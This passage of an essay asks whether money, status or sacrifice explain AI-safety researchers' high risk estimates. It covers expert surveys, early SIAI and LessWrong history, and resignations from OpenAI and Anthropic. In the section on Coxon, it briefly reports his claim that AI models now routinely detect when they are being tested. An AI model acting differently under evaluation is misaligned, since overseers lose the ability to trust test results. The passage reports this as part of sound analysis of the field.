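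Still, Berger's original job had nothing to do with AI, and he could have kept working in global health without changing his mind. AI also improved enormously during those years. The evidence for his early scepticism is his own account from 2026, so it is hard to know how low his first estimate was or when it started to rise. People who describe a conversion may also exaggerate how doubtful they used to be.

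### Estimates that rose while funding grew

Yudkowsky's estimate of AI risk has probably risen the most. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts it above 95%, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence in 2001 that he could solve the problem. Most of the rise seems to have come after the large grants began, as critics would predict.

However, MIRI's income did not follow the same pattern. Its contributions fell sharply after 2021, while his public message became bleaker. A charity that wanted donations would do better to say that more research could solve the problem than that the research would probably come too late. The big rise in his salary came only after he had become so pessimistic.

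An estimate can also rise because very powerful AI seems closer, even if it doesn't seem any more dangerous. The probability of a catastrophe by a certain date is roughly the probability that someone builds such an AI by then, multiplied by the probability that it causes a catastrophe if they do. Suppose that in 2010 a researcher thought there was a 10% chance of such an AI by 2050, and a 50% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if built. Her estimate of the risk by 2050 was 5%. If she now thinks there is a 90% chance of such an AI by 2050 and hasn't changed her mind about anything else, her estimate is 45%.

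That is almost as large as the difference between 5% and 50% that critics blame on incentives. But it can only explain estimates with a deadline. Someone who always expected powerful AI to arrive eventually, and who is asked whether it will ever cause a catastrophe, has no reason to give a higher number just because the date is nearer, unless she also thinks this leaves less time to prepare. It also explains little of the rise in Yudkowsky's estimate, because SIAI was already predicting superhuman AI by around 2010 when the institute was founded. If he had always expected it soon, his estimate must have risen mainly because he lost hope of making it safe.

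Surveys of people who work on these risks differ from Yudkowsky's case. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports median answers of 20% and 30% to two questions put to people at MIRI, OpenAI, Coefficient and other organisations in 2021. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

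So the typical estimate inside the field seems to have stayed about the same while its largest funder's AI budget grew more than tenfold. The two surveys used different questions and different respondents, so a moderate rise or fall could have gone unnoticed. But if more money steadily pushed estimates up, we would expect to see a clear increase.

### What AI researchers said over the same years

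The natural comparison is with people who know about AI but do not depend on safety grants for their income. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 participants in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The results of the last survey did not come out until September 2026.

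From the start, the surveys have included a question in which researchers imagine that machines can do everything people can, then divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

The 2023 survey also asked some people for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some researchers gave much higher probabilities. Another version asked only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI systems. Its median was 10%, even though it covered fewer kinds of catastrophe.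 A difference between 5% and 10% in these surveys may therefore come from the wording.

Of the researchers invited to take the survey, 21% responded in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that researchers who weren't concerned about AI may never have opened the survey and would have given different answers.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to think it unlikely that a rush of worried safety researchers produced the result. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. People who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

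The last reply also implies that the 5% figure is weak evidence about the true risk. If people who can't remember thinking about the subject give the same number as everyone else, then 5% may be what people say when they have no idea and don't want to say zero. The figure is still useful as a comparison with the safety field.

AI Impacts also responds to the suspicion that it designed the survey to please its funders, saying it has little reason to please anyone because money for such work has been easy to find. This is not very reassuring, since the selection version describes easy money from donors who already share one's concerns. A better defence is that the questions have hardly changed since 2016, so if they push people's answers up, they should do so by a similar amount each time.

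| Who answered | When | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, for "extremely bad" outcomes | 2016 | 5% |
| AI researchers, for extinction or similar | 2023 | 5% |
| AI researchers who had thought little about it | 2023 | 5% |
| People working on AI risk, on two questions | 2021 | 20% and 30% |
| Leaders in AI safety and related fields | 2026 | 25% |
| Audience at a public event at Harvard | 2025 or 2026 | Between 40% and 60% |

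People in the safety field give much higher estimates than AI researchers in general, as the incentive charge predicts. But the audience at Harvard gave even higher estimates before the event began. Most people who go to a public event are not paid to believe anything about its subject, and people already worried about AI are more likely to attend an event about it. If interest alone can bring together a group with a median of around 50%, salaries are not needed to explain the field's 25%.

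The spread of researchers' answers supports the same conclusion. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%, so about 66 people must have said 70% or more. If the same share of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts contacted held that view, about 1,000 would. Funders could fill many organisations with very worried AI researchers without changing anyone's mind.

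Many AI researchers also have a stake in the question because they do capabilities research or hope for a job in it, and this may lower their estimates. The gap between 5% and 25% could come from bias on either side, from differences in who joins the safety field, or from safety researchers knowing more about the subject. The surveys don't show how much each contributes.

### AI progress and funding grew together

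Changes in a person's estimate over time are hard to interpret because AI systems became far more capable during the same years that safety funding grew. A researcher who put the risk at 10% in 2016 and 40% in 2026 has seen ten years of new evidence and may also have had ten years of grants. We would expect her estimate to rise whether the evidence or the money influenced her. Knowing her salary in each year would not show which did, because the field tended to have more money when AI was more capable.

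AI researchers should be a useful comparison, since they saw the progress without receiving the safety grants. By 2023 the progress had clearly affected their forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that the researchers surveyed gave even odds to machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Yet their median estimate of the probability of the worst outcomes remained at 5%.

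AI researchers who answer in round numbers may stay at 5% until something changes their minds a great deal, and their own stake in AI may have kept them there. Their answers therefore don't show that progress in AI has no effect on estimates of the danger, or that any rise among safety researchers must have another cause. Surveys of people in the safety field also show no clear rise between 2021 and 2026 for money to explain. There seems to be no comparable survey that would show whether their estimates rose before 2021.

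Estimates may have started to rise among AI researchers too. Alexander reports that more than half of those in the 2024 survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster. In 2023 the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, so the increase could be substantial or very small. If it is real, progress in AI is a better explanation than safety grants, because most of these researchers were academics who don't study safety.

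Many experts were already worried about AI before the large grants. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which respondents gave about a one in three chance that superintelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. "Bad" covers much more than extinction, and some respondents came from conferences on advanced AI, where people take superintelligence more seriously than most people do. But the poll shows that high estimates of serious harm existed before 2014.

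Hinton and Bengio come closest to showing how progress in AI can change people's views without safety funding. They began their public warnings after long careers spent making AI more capable, and neither needed a safety grant to live on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists their risk estimates as 10% to 20% for Hinton and 20% for Bengio. Those figures are close to Amodei's and well above the median for AI researchers, but far below Karnofsky's 50% and Yudkowsky's 95%. Two people can't settle how much of the gap between their estimates and the higher ones comes from money, but they make it hard to argue that money is needed to explain a double-digit estimate.

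## Rewards other than money

Most people who discussed AI risk on mailing lists and blogs before 2014 earned nothing from it. They kept it up for years, so they presumably got something out of it. The arguments from chronology and forgone pay deal only with money, and a critic can answer that people also bend their judgement for respect, friendship or the feeling that their lives matter.

### What the early community offered

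In January 2000, about seven months before SIAI existed, Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* set out how to bring about smarter-than-human intelligence and proposed an institution to do it. The following year, an admirer on the Extropians mailing list half-joked that robots would one day remember his words and "weep with gratitude". Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: One for the history books*, replied that a place in history was a bad reason to do anything, and that he would rather have ten more IQ points than any amount of fame. He said that what mattered was the six billion lives the singularity would touch. His reply shows that he thought fame an unworthy motive, though people can be moved by motives they disapprove of. It also shows how much his mission offered him, since very few jobs let people believe that their work may affect everyone alive.

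The work also brought company and recognition. SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI and threats to humanity, started in February 2000. *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (Yudkowsky, 2002) invited anyone who wanted to meet the regulars to the list's first live chat. By 2004, SIAI was holding an online meeting for volunteers every Sunday evening. In that year's May bulletin, Emerson thanked nine volunteers by name, along with donors who gave as little as $10 a month. The bulletin's appeal for donations to help pay Yudkowsky a "subsistence salary" also called him "one of the leading experts" on moral AI, so he had standing among its readers even though he was short of money.

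The audience grew quickly after that. According to Timelines, the institute ran its first Singularity Summit, a public conference, at Stanford in 2006 and repeated it every year until 2012. LessWrong followed in 2009. Its readers award points, called karma, to posts and comments they like, and SIAI described the site as a key place to find recruits. In December 2009 a standard AI textbook cited Yudkowsky for the first time.

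Some recruits lived together as visiting fellows, mostly without pay. Salamon (2009) wrote in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* that working with the group had transformed her world, and that capable people too timid to apply were destroying the world "by failing to save it". A software developer from Sweden who spent five weeks of holiday there that summer called the others the smartest and most dedicated people they had ever met. The developer then found a job in California, partly to earn money to donate.

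Newcomers could also rise fast. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Luke Muehlhauser recalled thinking he was not special enough to apply even for an unpaid fellowship. He was running SIAI within nine months of first contacting it.

Influence over government policy was the one reward that hardly existed before 2014. It could much more plausibly explain why people stay worried now, when company heads publicly debate how fast AI should advance and political funds that favour AI safety help pay for election campaigns.

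### What being worried cost

Outside the community, the same beliefs could damage a person's reputation. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a LessWrong post by a graduate student in pure mathematics, reported that most of the clever people the student knew who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible, and that others avoided the subject so as not to be associated with him. The student objected in particular to his remark that if a meteorite hit him, a colleague would take over "seeing the planet through to safety". Yudkowsky and others had persuaded one commenter to take the danger more seriously, but the commenter still wondered whether to be seen on the site at all. In 2014 the student added that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of SIAI, but other people at the time also said that many laughed at the concern.

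How much a person could lose by talking about superintelligence depended on their position. A mathematician hoping for a university post could lose a good deal, but Yudkowsky had no academic job to lose and was already a leading figure on the SL4 mailing list.

The same post quotes another LessWrong writer, Yvain, on why people hold beliefs that make others think them stupid. Yvain suggests that people want to feel they have high status as well as to have it. Someone who believes in a conspiracy behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 loses most people's respect, but can feel that he has discovered a "deep and important secret". If this theory is right, ridicule is weak evidence that the people who warned early about AI risk got no reward. But a critic who relies on the theory can explain their concern equally well whether others admired them or laughed at them.

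Social pressure may sometimes have made people less worried about AI. In a December 2004 SL4 post, *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a writer who seems to be Yudkowsky explained why he had once been sure that a superintelligence would be benevolent. His parents and others had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality, and he thought that arguing against them had set him up for the mistake.

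### What people pay for work they like

Economists call the extra money a job pays to make up for something unpleasant about it, or for the lack of something pleasant, a *compensating differential*. A night shift, for example, may pay more than the same work by day. Likewise, people will accept less pay for a job with other attractions.

It is hard to measure how much less, because the best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom. A simple comparison can therefore hide the pay they give up for that freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) avoided this problem by comparing different job offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs, 66 of whom had received at least two research offers, for a total of 166. Firms that let their scientists publish offered the same biologist about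 25% less than firms that did not. When Stern compared the offers without accounting for who received them, the difference disappeared.

The 25% estimate is weaker than the study's design. Stern had usable salary data for only 123 offers, and more than nine in ten jobs allowed publishing, so the result depends on about a dozen offers that did not. When he left out university jobs, the discount got smaller and was only marginally significant.

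Not all scientists would accept lower pay in order to publish. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering about the trade-off. Some would hardly give up publishing at any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Students who cared more about recognition from their peers put a higher price on publishing, as did those who cared more about contributing to society. So two scientists can take the same pay cut, one for status and the other to do some good. A third may take it for money, because publications can lead to better-paid work later, as Sauermann and Roach point out in *The Price of Silence*.

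Most people give up little pay by working for a nonprofit. Johnston and Johnston (2020), in *Is Compassion a Good Career Move?*, used Florida tax records to follow about 178,000 moves between nonprofits and ordinary businesses. Nonprofit workers earned 5.5% less on average, but most of the gap came from differences between the workers. The same person earned about 1% less at a nonprofit. The loss was 13% in legal aid and 10% for people near the top of the pay scale. Johnston and Johnston suggest that senior managers may accept less pay for more influence over what the organisation does, though rules against excessive pay at nonprofits could also explain their loss. The records don't show working hours, so some people may have accepted lower pay for shorter hours.

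Belief in the cause also seems to matter. Temple University (2025) reported a study of American nonprofits whose costs rose because of a higher minimum wage. Many of their chief executives took a pay cut, and according to The NonProfit Times, the cuts were larger for those the researchers expected to believe more strongly in the mission.

An engineer who leaves an AI company for a safety nonprofit may give up more than half her income, far more than the average discount in any of these studies. She must value something about the new job a great deal, but it could be something that benefits her. A successful barrister who becomes a judge may take a large pay cut and gain prestige, and nobody concludes that he has stopped caring about his own interests. Similarly, a safety researcher's lower pay shows that money was not the main reason for her choice, but not that she had no selfish reason.

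### Which rewards depend on the belief

As with pay, the risk of bias depends on what a researcher would lose by changing her mind. She may accept a lower salary in exchange for a pleasant office, but the office gives her no reason to think AI is dangerous.

| Reward | Available before 2014? | What she would lose by deciding AI was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of mission | Yes | Nearly all of it |
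| Standing | Yes, in a small community | A lot if people admire alarm, less if they admire good arguments |
| Belonging | Yes | Shared work, and perhaps some friends |
| Audience | Yes, and growing from 2006 | Some readers, though a convert might attract others |
| Influence over policy | Hardly any | Her influence through safety groups |

A sense of mission is the reward most closely tied to belief in AI risk, and it was there from the start. It is therefore a better candidate than money for explaining why people stayed worried about AI between 2000 and 2014. But like donations, it doesn't explain why someone would put the chance of human extinction at 50% rather than 5%, since a 5% chance would give their life as much purpose.

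### When every satisfaction counts as an incentive

Critics can take this argument too far. Anyone who sincerely believes something gets some satisfaction from it, if only from thinking they are right. LeCun may enjoy being calm while others panic, and the founders of Mechanize may find as much meaning in automating the economy as Soares finds in trying to stop superintelligence. If these rewards count as incentives, everyone in the debate has one, and incentives can't explain why some people put the risk at 5% and others at 50%.

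Philosophers have made the same objection to psychological egoism, the theory that people always act out of self-interest. Suppose a mother gives her last food to her child. An egoist can say that she did it for the satisfaction, but he would have said the same if she had eaten the food herself. His theory fits whatever she does, so we can't use it to predict what she will do.

To avoid this problem, a critic has to name a particular reward that a researcher would lose by lowering her estimate, and that she would get whether or not the estimate was right. Other people's respect doesn't automatically meet the second condition. If her colleagues respect people who spot mistakes, wanting their respect should make her more accurate.

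The studies of publishing show that researchers can measure motives like these separately. Someone could ask safety researchers how much they care about their colleagues' opinion of them, then compare the risk estimates of people with similar knowledge and jobs. The status version predicts higher estimates from those who care most. No such study seems to exist.

### Whether people rise by alarm or by argument

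An experimenter could also test who gains standing in the community by writing two equally well-argued essays, one concluding that the risk is higher than most LessWrong readers think and the other that it is lower, and showing each to a random half of those readers. If the alarming essay reliably won more votes, that would directly support the status version.

The existing evidence is much weaker. One commenter under the 2010 post noted that most people on LessWrong had not signed up for cryonics (having one's body frozen in the hope of later revival), although Yudkowsky recommended it. Their disagreement had earned good karma. Another said that people who still disagreed after reading Yudkowsky's long series of essays were often considered too stupid to understand them. These are two people's impressions, and cryonics is a different subject from AI risk.

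Prominent critics did get a hearing. The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky in 2008 about how suddenly AI would advance, and MIRI later published the debate as a book. Karnofsky posted his critique of SIAI on LessWrong itself. Ben Goertzel was SIAI's director of research from 2007 to 2010 while leading a project to build general AI. But all three had some standing of their own, and a 22-year-old newcomer might have found it harder to disagree.

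Well-known people who worry about AI risk also give widely varying estimates of it, so nobody seems to need to say 50% to be taken seriously. This counts against a simple version of the claim that people express concern to gain status. But none of their estimates is as low as the typical AI researcher's, and someone who said 1% might be received less warmly.

The best evidence for the status version comes from inside the movement. Agarwalla, who wrote *Monetary and social incentives in longtermist careers* (2023), was running career support for people entering the field and was sympathetic to it. She reported that the main funders and organisations had spent years deliberately raising the prestige of AI safety, and that jobs in it brought access to well-known people. She also thought that people who agreed with the prevailing view were challenged less than people who disagreed. This could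 bias estimates of the risk without anyone noticing. But she relied on her own observations and conversations, and she was writing about which careers people chose, not how large they thought the risk was.

A commenter on her post wanted to compare the estimates of safety researchers at AI companies with those of researchers at independent groups. But the most worried people are unlikely to join AI companies, so following people who change jobs would again be better. AI companies also usually pay more, so separating the effect of belonging from the effect of money would require studying people who moved between groups with similar salaries but different views.

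## What personal sacrifice shows about a belief

A few people have publicly left leading AI companies, given safety as a reason, and put a lot of money at risk by doing so. Defenders of the forgone-pay argument often mention them first. The argument usually depends on guesses about what a researcher could earn elsewhere, but these people already had the job or the shares.

### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit papers

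Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI's exit papers required him to promise not to criticise it. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes reporting by Kelsey Piper of Vox, who found that the promise lasted for life and that people who signed could not admit it existed. If departing employees refused to sign, OpenAI threatened to take back the shares they had already earned or make them impossible to sell. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* concludes that most departing employees probably signed.

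Kokotajlo refused to sign. His shares were worth about $2 million, according to Time. He thought they made up about 85% of his family's wealth, so losing them would have left the family with roughly $350,000. But he never lost them. After Vox reported on the exit terms, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

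It is therefore wrong to say that he gave up $2 million. But he seems to have expected to lose the money when he refused to sign, and that is what matters for judging his motives. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had expected a small news story and some sympathy from people in AI safety, and that the uproar among OpenAI's staff surprised him. He could also have signed, kept the shares and criticised OpenAI anyway, since the company probably would not have sued him. He and his wife took this argument seriously, and he suspects that many others accepted it.

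He also gave Patel two reasons the money mattered less to him than it might seem. His family was comfortable without the shares after two years on an OpenAI salary. He also thought superintelligent AI would probably transform the world by the end of the decade, so he wondered what good the extra money would do him afterwards.

Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI killing everyone at about 80%. His refusal is only indirect evidence that he believes this, because he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI and wasn't sure at the time what he would say. It is more direct evidence that he distrusted the company.

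Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed around the same time, may have lost more in the end. Kokotajlo believes that Aschenbrenner had been there less than a year and had no vested shares, and that he refused when OpenAI offered to let some vest if he signed. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund that bets on progress in AI, so he could still profit from the technology without the shares.

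### Coxon's two months

Jacob Coxon lost his Anthropic shares when he resigned in September 2026. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked there for four months and that employees' shares begin to vest after six. Other researchers had resigned over safety before him, but Mills points out that they had been at their companies for years and had presumably collected their shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars, though neither Alexander nor Mills gives a value for the grant.

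Coxon could have waited two months, collected his first shares and then published the same warning. His decision not to wait is hard to explain if he mainly wanted money. It is easier to explain if he thought the danger was urgent, or if he wanted as much publicity as possible, since a researcher who gives up his shares makes a better story. He may have had both motives, and people who seek publicity for a warning usually believe it.

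Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, but he still had shares in OpenAI, where he used to work. Whether those shares gave him a reason to exaggerate depends on how such warnings affect share prices. If the warnings frighten investors, he was acting against his own financial interest. If talk of danger makes AI companies look powerful and valuable, as supporters of the company version believe, he might still have profited through OpenAI. His resignation therefore doesn't fully answer that version, although giving up shares in one AI company to raise the price of another would be an unlikely way to try to make money.

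### Hinton, and the people who stayed

Geoffrey Hinton probably gave up less money than Coxon did. He was 75 when he left Google in 2023, and he gave his age as one reason. He had also sold a company to Google ten years earlier. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how that would affect Google, but he added that Google had acted responsibly, so he wasn't resigning in protest. In warning about AI, he mainly risked his pride in his own work. He told the New York Times that a part of him now regretted that work.

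Many people who share these fears have kept their jobs. One is Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and replied to Coxon's announcement by saying that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

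Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, partly over safety, to start their own firm in 2021. Doing so had made all seven of them billionaires by 2025, according to Forbes, and they have since pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Someone writing in 2021 might have described their departure as a sacrifice, because nobody knew then what Anthropic would be worth.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from Coefficient Giving to Anthropic, tried to limit how growing rich might affect him. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares fall, but he admitted that some risk of bias remained. A reader asked why he would accept shares at all, since his job was to help shape the character of Anthropic's AI and he might one day have to say that it was unsafe. Another person thought shares could help an employee persuade colleagues, because they would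 know he was asking them to accept a loss that he would take too.

None of this shows that the people who stay are insincere. If they think a careful company should build AI before a careless one does, they have a reason to stay even if they are very worried.

### Why a costly act is hard to fake

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained what economists call costly signalling, in which an expensive act can reveal something that other people can't observe. Suppose able workers are worth $50,000 more to an employer than other workers, but employers can't tell them apart. A difficult degree costs an able worker $30,000 in fees and effort, and costs anyone else $70,000. If employers pay the extra $50,000 only to graduates, an able worker would gain $20,000 by getting the degree and anyone else would lose $20,000. So only able workers get it, and employers can treat it as evidence of ability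 even if it teaches nothing useful.

A degree signals ability because it is harder to get for people who lack that ability. If everyone could get one for $30,000, everyone would, and employers would learn nothing from it. Similarly, for a resignation to be good evidence of sincerity, it must be a smaller sacrifice for a sincere person than for someone pretending.

Kokotajlo's explanation to Patel fits this condition well. If he expected AI to transform the world by 2030, $2 million in shares was worth less to him than to someone who saw AI as ordinary software. His remark about the money makes his refusal better evidence of what he believed, although it also makes the sacrifice seem less heroic.

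A person also gives up little by resigning if they are already rich, were about to retire or have been offered a better job. According to Goertzel, Coxon has said he hopes to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo now leads. Such work may reward him with attention and a sense of purpose, but few people would choose it over an Anthropic salary unless they thought the danger was real.

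The anthropologist Joseph Henrich developed a related idea in 2009 to explain why people adopt some beliefs and not others. People learn much of what they believe from others, so they risk being misled by someone who says one thing and believes another. Henrich argued that they protect themselves by looking for credibility-enhancing displays, which are acts that someone would be unlikely to perform without holding the belief. If a man tells his neighbours that a wild mushroom is safe to eat, they will be more inclined to believe him once he has eaten one.

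On Henrich's account, a person can send a signal without intending to. This fits Kokotajlo, who was nervous about media attention and didn't expect much of it. His refusal is good evidence of sincerity if someone who didn't distrust OpenAI would have been unlikely to refuse.

When the man eats the mushroom, his neighbours can see whether he falls ill, so his act tests his claim as well as his honesty. But Coxon's resignation tests only his honesty, because AI will be just as dangerous or safe as if he had stayed.

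Henrich's theory also explains how costly acts can spread false beliefs. He drew on a study by Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler of 83 American communes, most founded in the nineteenth century. The religious communes that demanded more sacrifices, such as giving up alcohol or contact with outsiders, tended to last longer. Their doctrines often contradicted one another, so at least some of these communes were using sacrifice to maintain a false belief.

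### Martyrs on opposite sides

People argued about what sacrifice proves long before AI. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal wrote in his *Pensées* that he believed only histories whose witnesses would let their throats be cut. Friedrich Nietzsche took the opposite view in *The Antichrist*, written in 1888. He asked whether the cross was an argument, and he thought the deaths of martyrs had done great harm because they persuaded people that any cause someone would die for must have something in it.

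English history supports Nietzsche's view. In 1535 Henry VIII had Thomas More beheaded for refusing to accept that the king, rather than the pope, was head of the English Church. In 1556 Mary I had Thomas Cranmer, a former archbishop, burned as a heretic for beliefs that included rejecting the pope's authority. Both were learned men who knew the arguments well, but they held opposing views about the pope, so at least one of them was wrong. In 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate group in California made a far greater sacrifice than forgoing $2 million when they killed themselves, believing that a spacecraft following a comet would collect them.

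Pascal's remark is easier to defend if it applies only to witnesses. Someone who dies rather than deny having seen an event is probably not lying about it, although they may have misunderstood it. More and Cranmer, however, died for opinions about authority in the Church, which they could not have settled by observation.

In his announcement, Coxon said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked beside them and so was a witness to what they believed. His sacrifice makes it very unlikely that he invented this account, and Hubinger confirmed it. Coxon also said that the companies were gambling with people's lives. His sacrifice supports that claim much less, because the claim depends on a forecast about machines that don't yet exist.

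Personal sacrifice also doesn't support only one side of the debate. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman owned no shares in OpenAI and took a salary of $76,001 in 2024. If giving up money made a person's judgement more reliable, this would be a reason to trust Altman's decision to keep building more powerful AI. Critics could reasonably answer that he was already very rich and that running OpenAI gives him power, but they should then be willing to look for other rewards when a safety researcher gives up money.

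### Whether paying a price strengthens the belief

A sacrifice may even make someone's later judgement worse. A person who gave up $2 million over a danger would find it painful to learn that the danger was small. Psychologists use the term *effort justification* for the tendency to value something more because one has sacrificed or suffered for it.

In 1959 Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills tested whether people value a group more when joining it is unpleasant. Their subjects were 63 women students who had volunteered for a discussion group about sex. Some first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, while others read milder words or nothing. All of them then listened to a recording of the group, which the experimenters had made as boring as possible. The women who had gone through the most embarrassing test rated the discussion most highly. In 1966 Harold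 Gerard and Grover Mathewson found a similar pattern using electric shocks, which made it harder to argue that the sexual material had aroused the students' interest.

These experiments measured how much people liked a group, not how likely they thought an event was. They suggest that Coxon might now value the company of other worried people more than he did before he resigned. They don't show that he would raise his estimate of the chance of extinction from, say, 20% to 50%.

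For many years, the standard example of people taking that further step was *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago woman who claimed to receive messages from space. She predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers, some of whom had given up jobs and possessions. According to the book, when neither the flood nor the saucers came, the most committed believers became more convinced, and the group, which had avoided publicity, began trying to win converts. Festinger argued that people with so much invested in the prophecy could not bear to admit it was false.

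Thomas Kelly disputed nearly all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), after reading previously closed archive material. He found that the group had been looking for converts well before the predicted date of the flood. After the date passed, Martin recanted, the group soon broke up and recruiting stopped. He also found that the researchers had interfered heavily. Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority within the group and later admitted that he had helped to bring about its most dramatic events. Kelly concludes that the book's main claims were false and that its authors knew it.

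Martin later led another religious group as Sister Thedra, so she cannot have abandoned all her beliefs. But if Kelly is right, the group in *When Prophecy Fails*, the most famous example of people keeping a belief because of what they had given up for it, mostly abandoned that belief. Critics should not use the book to argue that Kokotajlo or Coxon can no longer change their minds.

Kelly's findings don't refute the experiments on effort justification, which never depended on the Chicago group. But other evidence casts doubt on the wider theory behind them. In 2024, 39 laboratories together repeated a classic experiment in which people write essays against their own opinions. The theory predicts that people will change their minds more if they feel they chose to write the essay, but the laboratories found no such difference.

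Kokotajlo's later forecasts suggest that he could still respond publicly to reassuring evidence after his stand against OpenAI. In 2025 his group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people at almost everything around the end of 2027. That November he said his median estimate for human-level AI had moved into the 2030s, though his group brought its forecasts forward again in 2026. In November he revised only his estimate of when powerful AI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be.

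Effort justification should also affect people who build AI. Hinton spent about fifty years on neural networks, often while other researchers thought they would never work. If effort makes people value what they have worked for, it should have strongly inclined him to keep thinking that his work was good for the world. He changed his mind despite that pressure, which makes his change of mind better evidence than the salary he gave up.

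### When a sacrifice does bear on the danger

Nietzsche went too far if he meant that a sacrifice is no evidence at all for the cause, because a warning is stronger evidence when the person giving it clearly isn't lying. If Coxon's lost shares persuade a reader that he means what he says, the reader should take his opinion into account, as they would an honest plumber's opinion about a boiler.

Giving up money for a belief can also test that belief. Before Kokotajlo refused to sign, he had a $2 million incentive to find a flaw in his own position, and a clever argument that he could sign and speak anyway. He still distrusted OpenAI. After he refused, he had a reason to keep distrusting it, because he would have looked foolish if OpenAI had turned out to be trustworthy. So what people believed just before a sacrifice deserves more weight than any higher estimate they give afterwards.

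The sacrifice matters more if the person had inside knowledge. Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who left with much of his wealth in OpenAI shares he could not yet sell. He thinks AI companies are overvalued, partly because they capture only a fraction of the economic value their models create. An investor would want to know what Ho had seen of the company's finances, but wouldn't sell everything merely because he had quit.

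Coxon also had inside knowledge, but he reported fairly modest things from it. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would under pressure. He also said that AI models now routinely detect when someone is testing them. This makes reassuring test results harder to rely on, but companies and outside researchers had already published evidence that models do this.

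Coxon's beliefs before he joined the companies also matter. Goertzel reports that in 2021 he was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in politics and technology, whose funders reportedly included effective altruist grantmakers. In 2022, according to one reading of a foundation's filings, Coxon received a scholarship of about $20,000 from Moskovitz's foundation, though Goertzel calls the exact figure online gossip. If Coxon was already very worried in 2022, his worry in 2026 is weaker evidence of what he saw at the companies than if he had arrived as a sceptic. It is still some evidence, because three years there could have reassured him and evidently did not.

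### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers separates what a sacrifice shows about sincerity from what it shows about accuracy. Suppose 10,000 people each warn of a different danger, and 2,000 of them are right about how large their danger is. People may be slightly more likely to be sincere when they are right, so suppose also that 1,200 of the 2,000 who are right are sincere and 3,800 of the 8,000 who are wrong are sincere, which is half of the 10,000 overall.

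Suppose one in ten sincere people makes a large sacrifice for the warning, but only one in 200 insincere people does.

| | Sincere and made a sacrifice | Insincere and made a sacrifice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about the danger | 120 | 4 | 124 |
| Wrong about the danger | 380 | 21 | 401 |
| Total | 500 | 25 | 525 |

Before hearing about any sacrifice, a reader should think there is a 50% chance that a given person is sincere and a 20% chance that they are right. Of the 525 people who made a sacrifice, 500 are sincere and 124 are right, so learning that someone made a sacrifice raises the chance that they are sincere to 95%, but the chance that they are right to only 24%.

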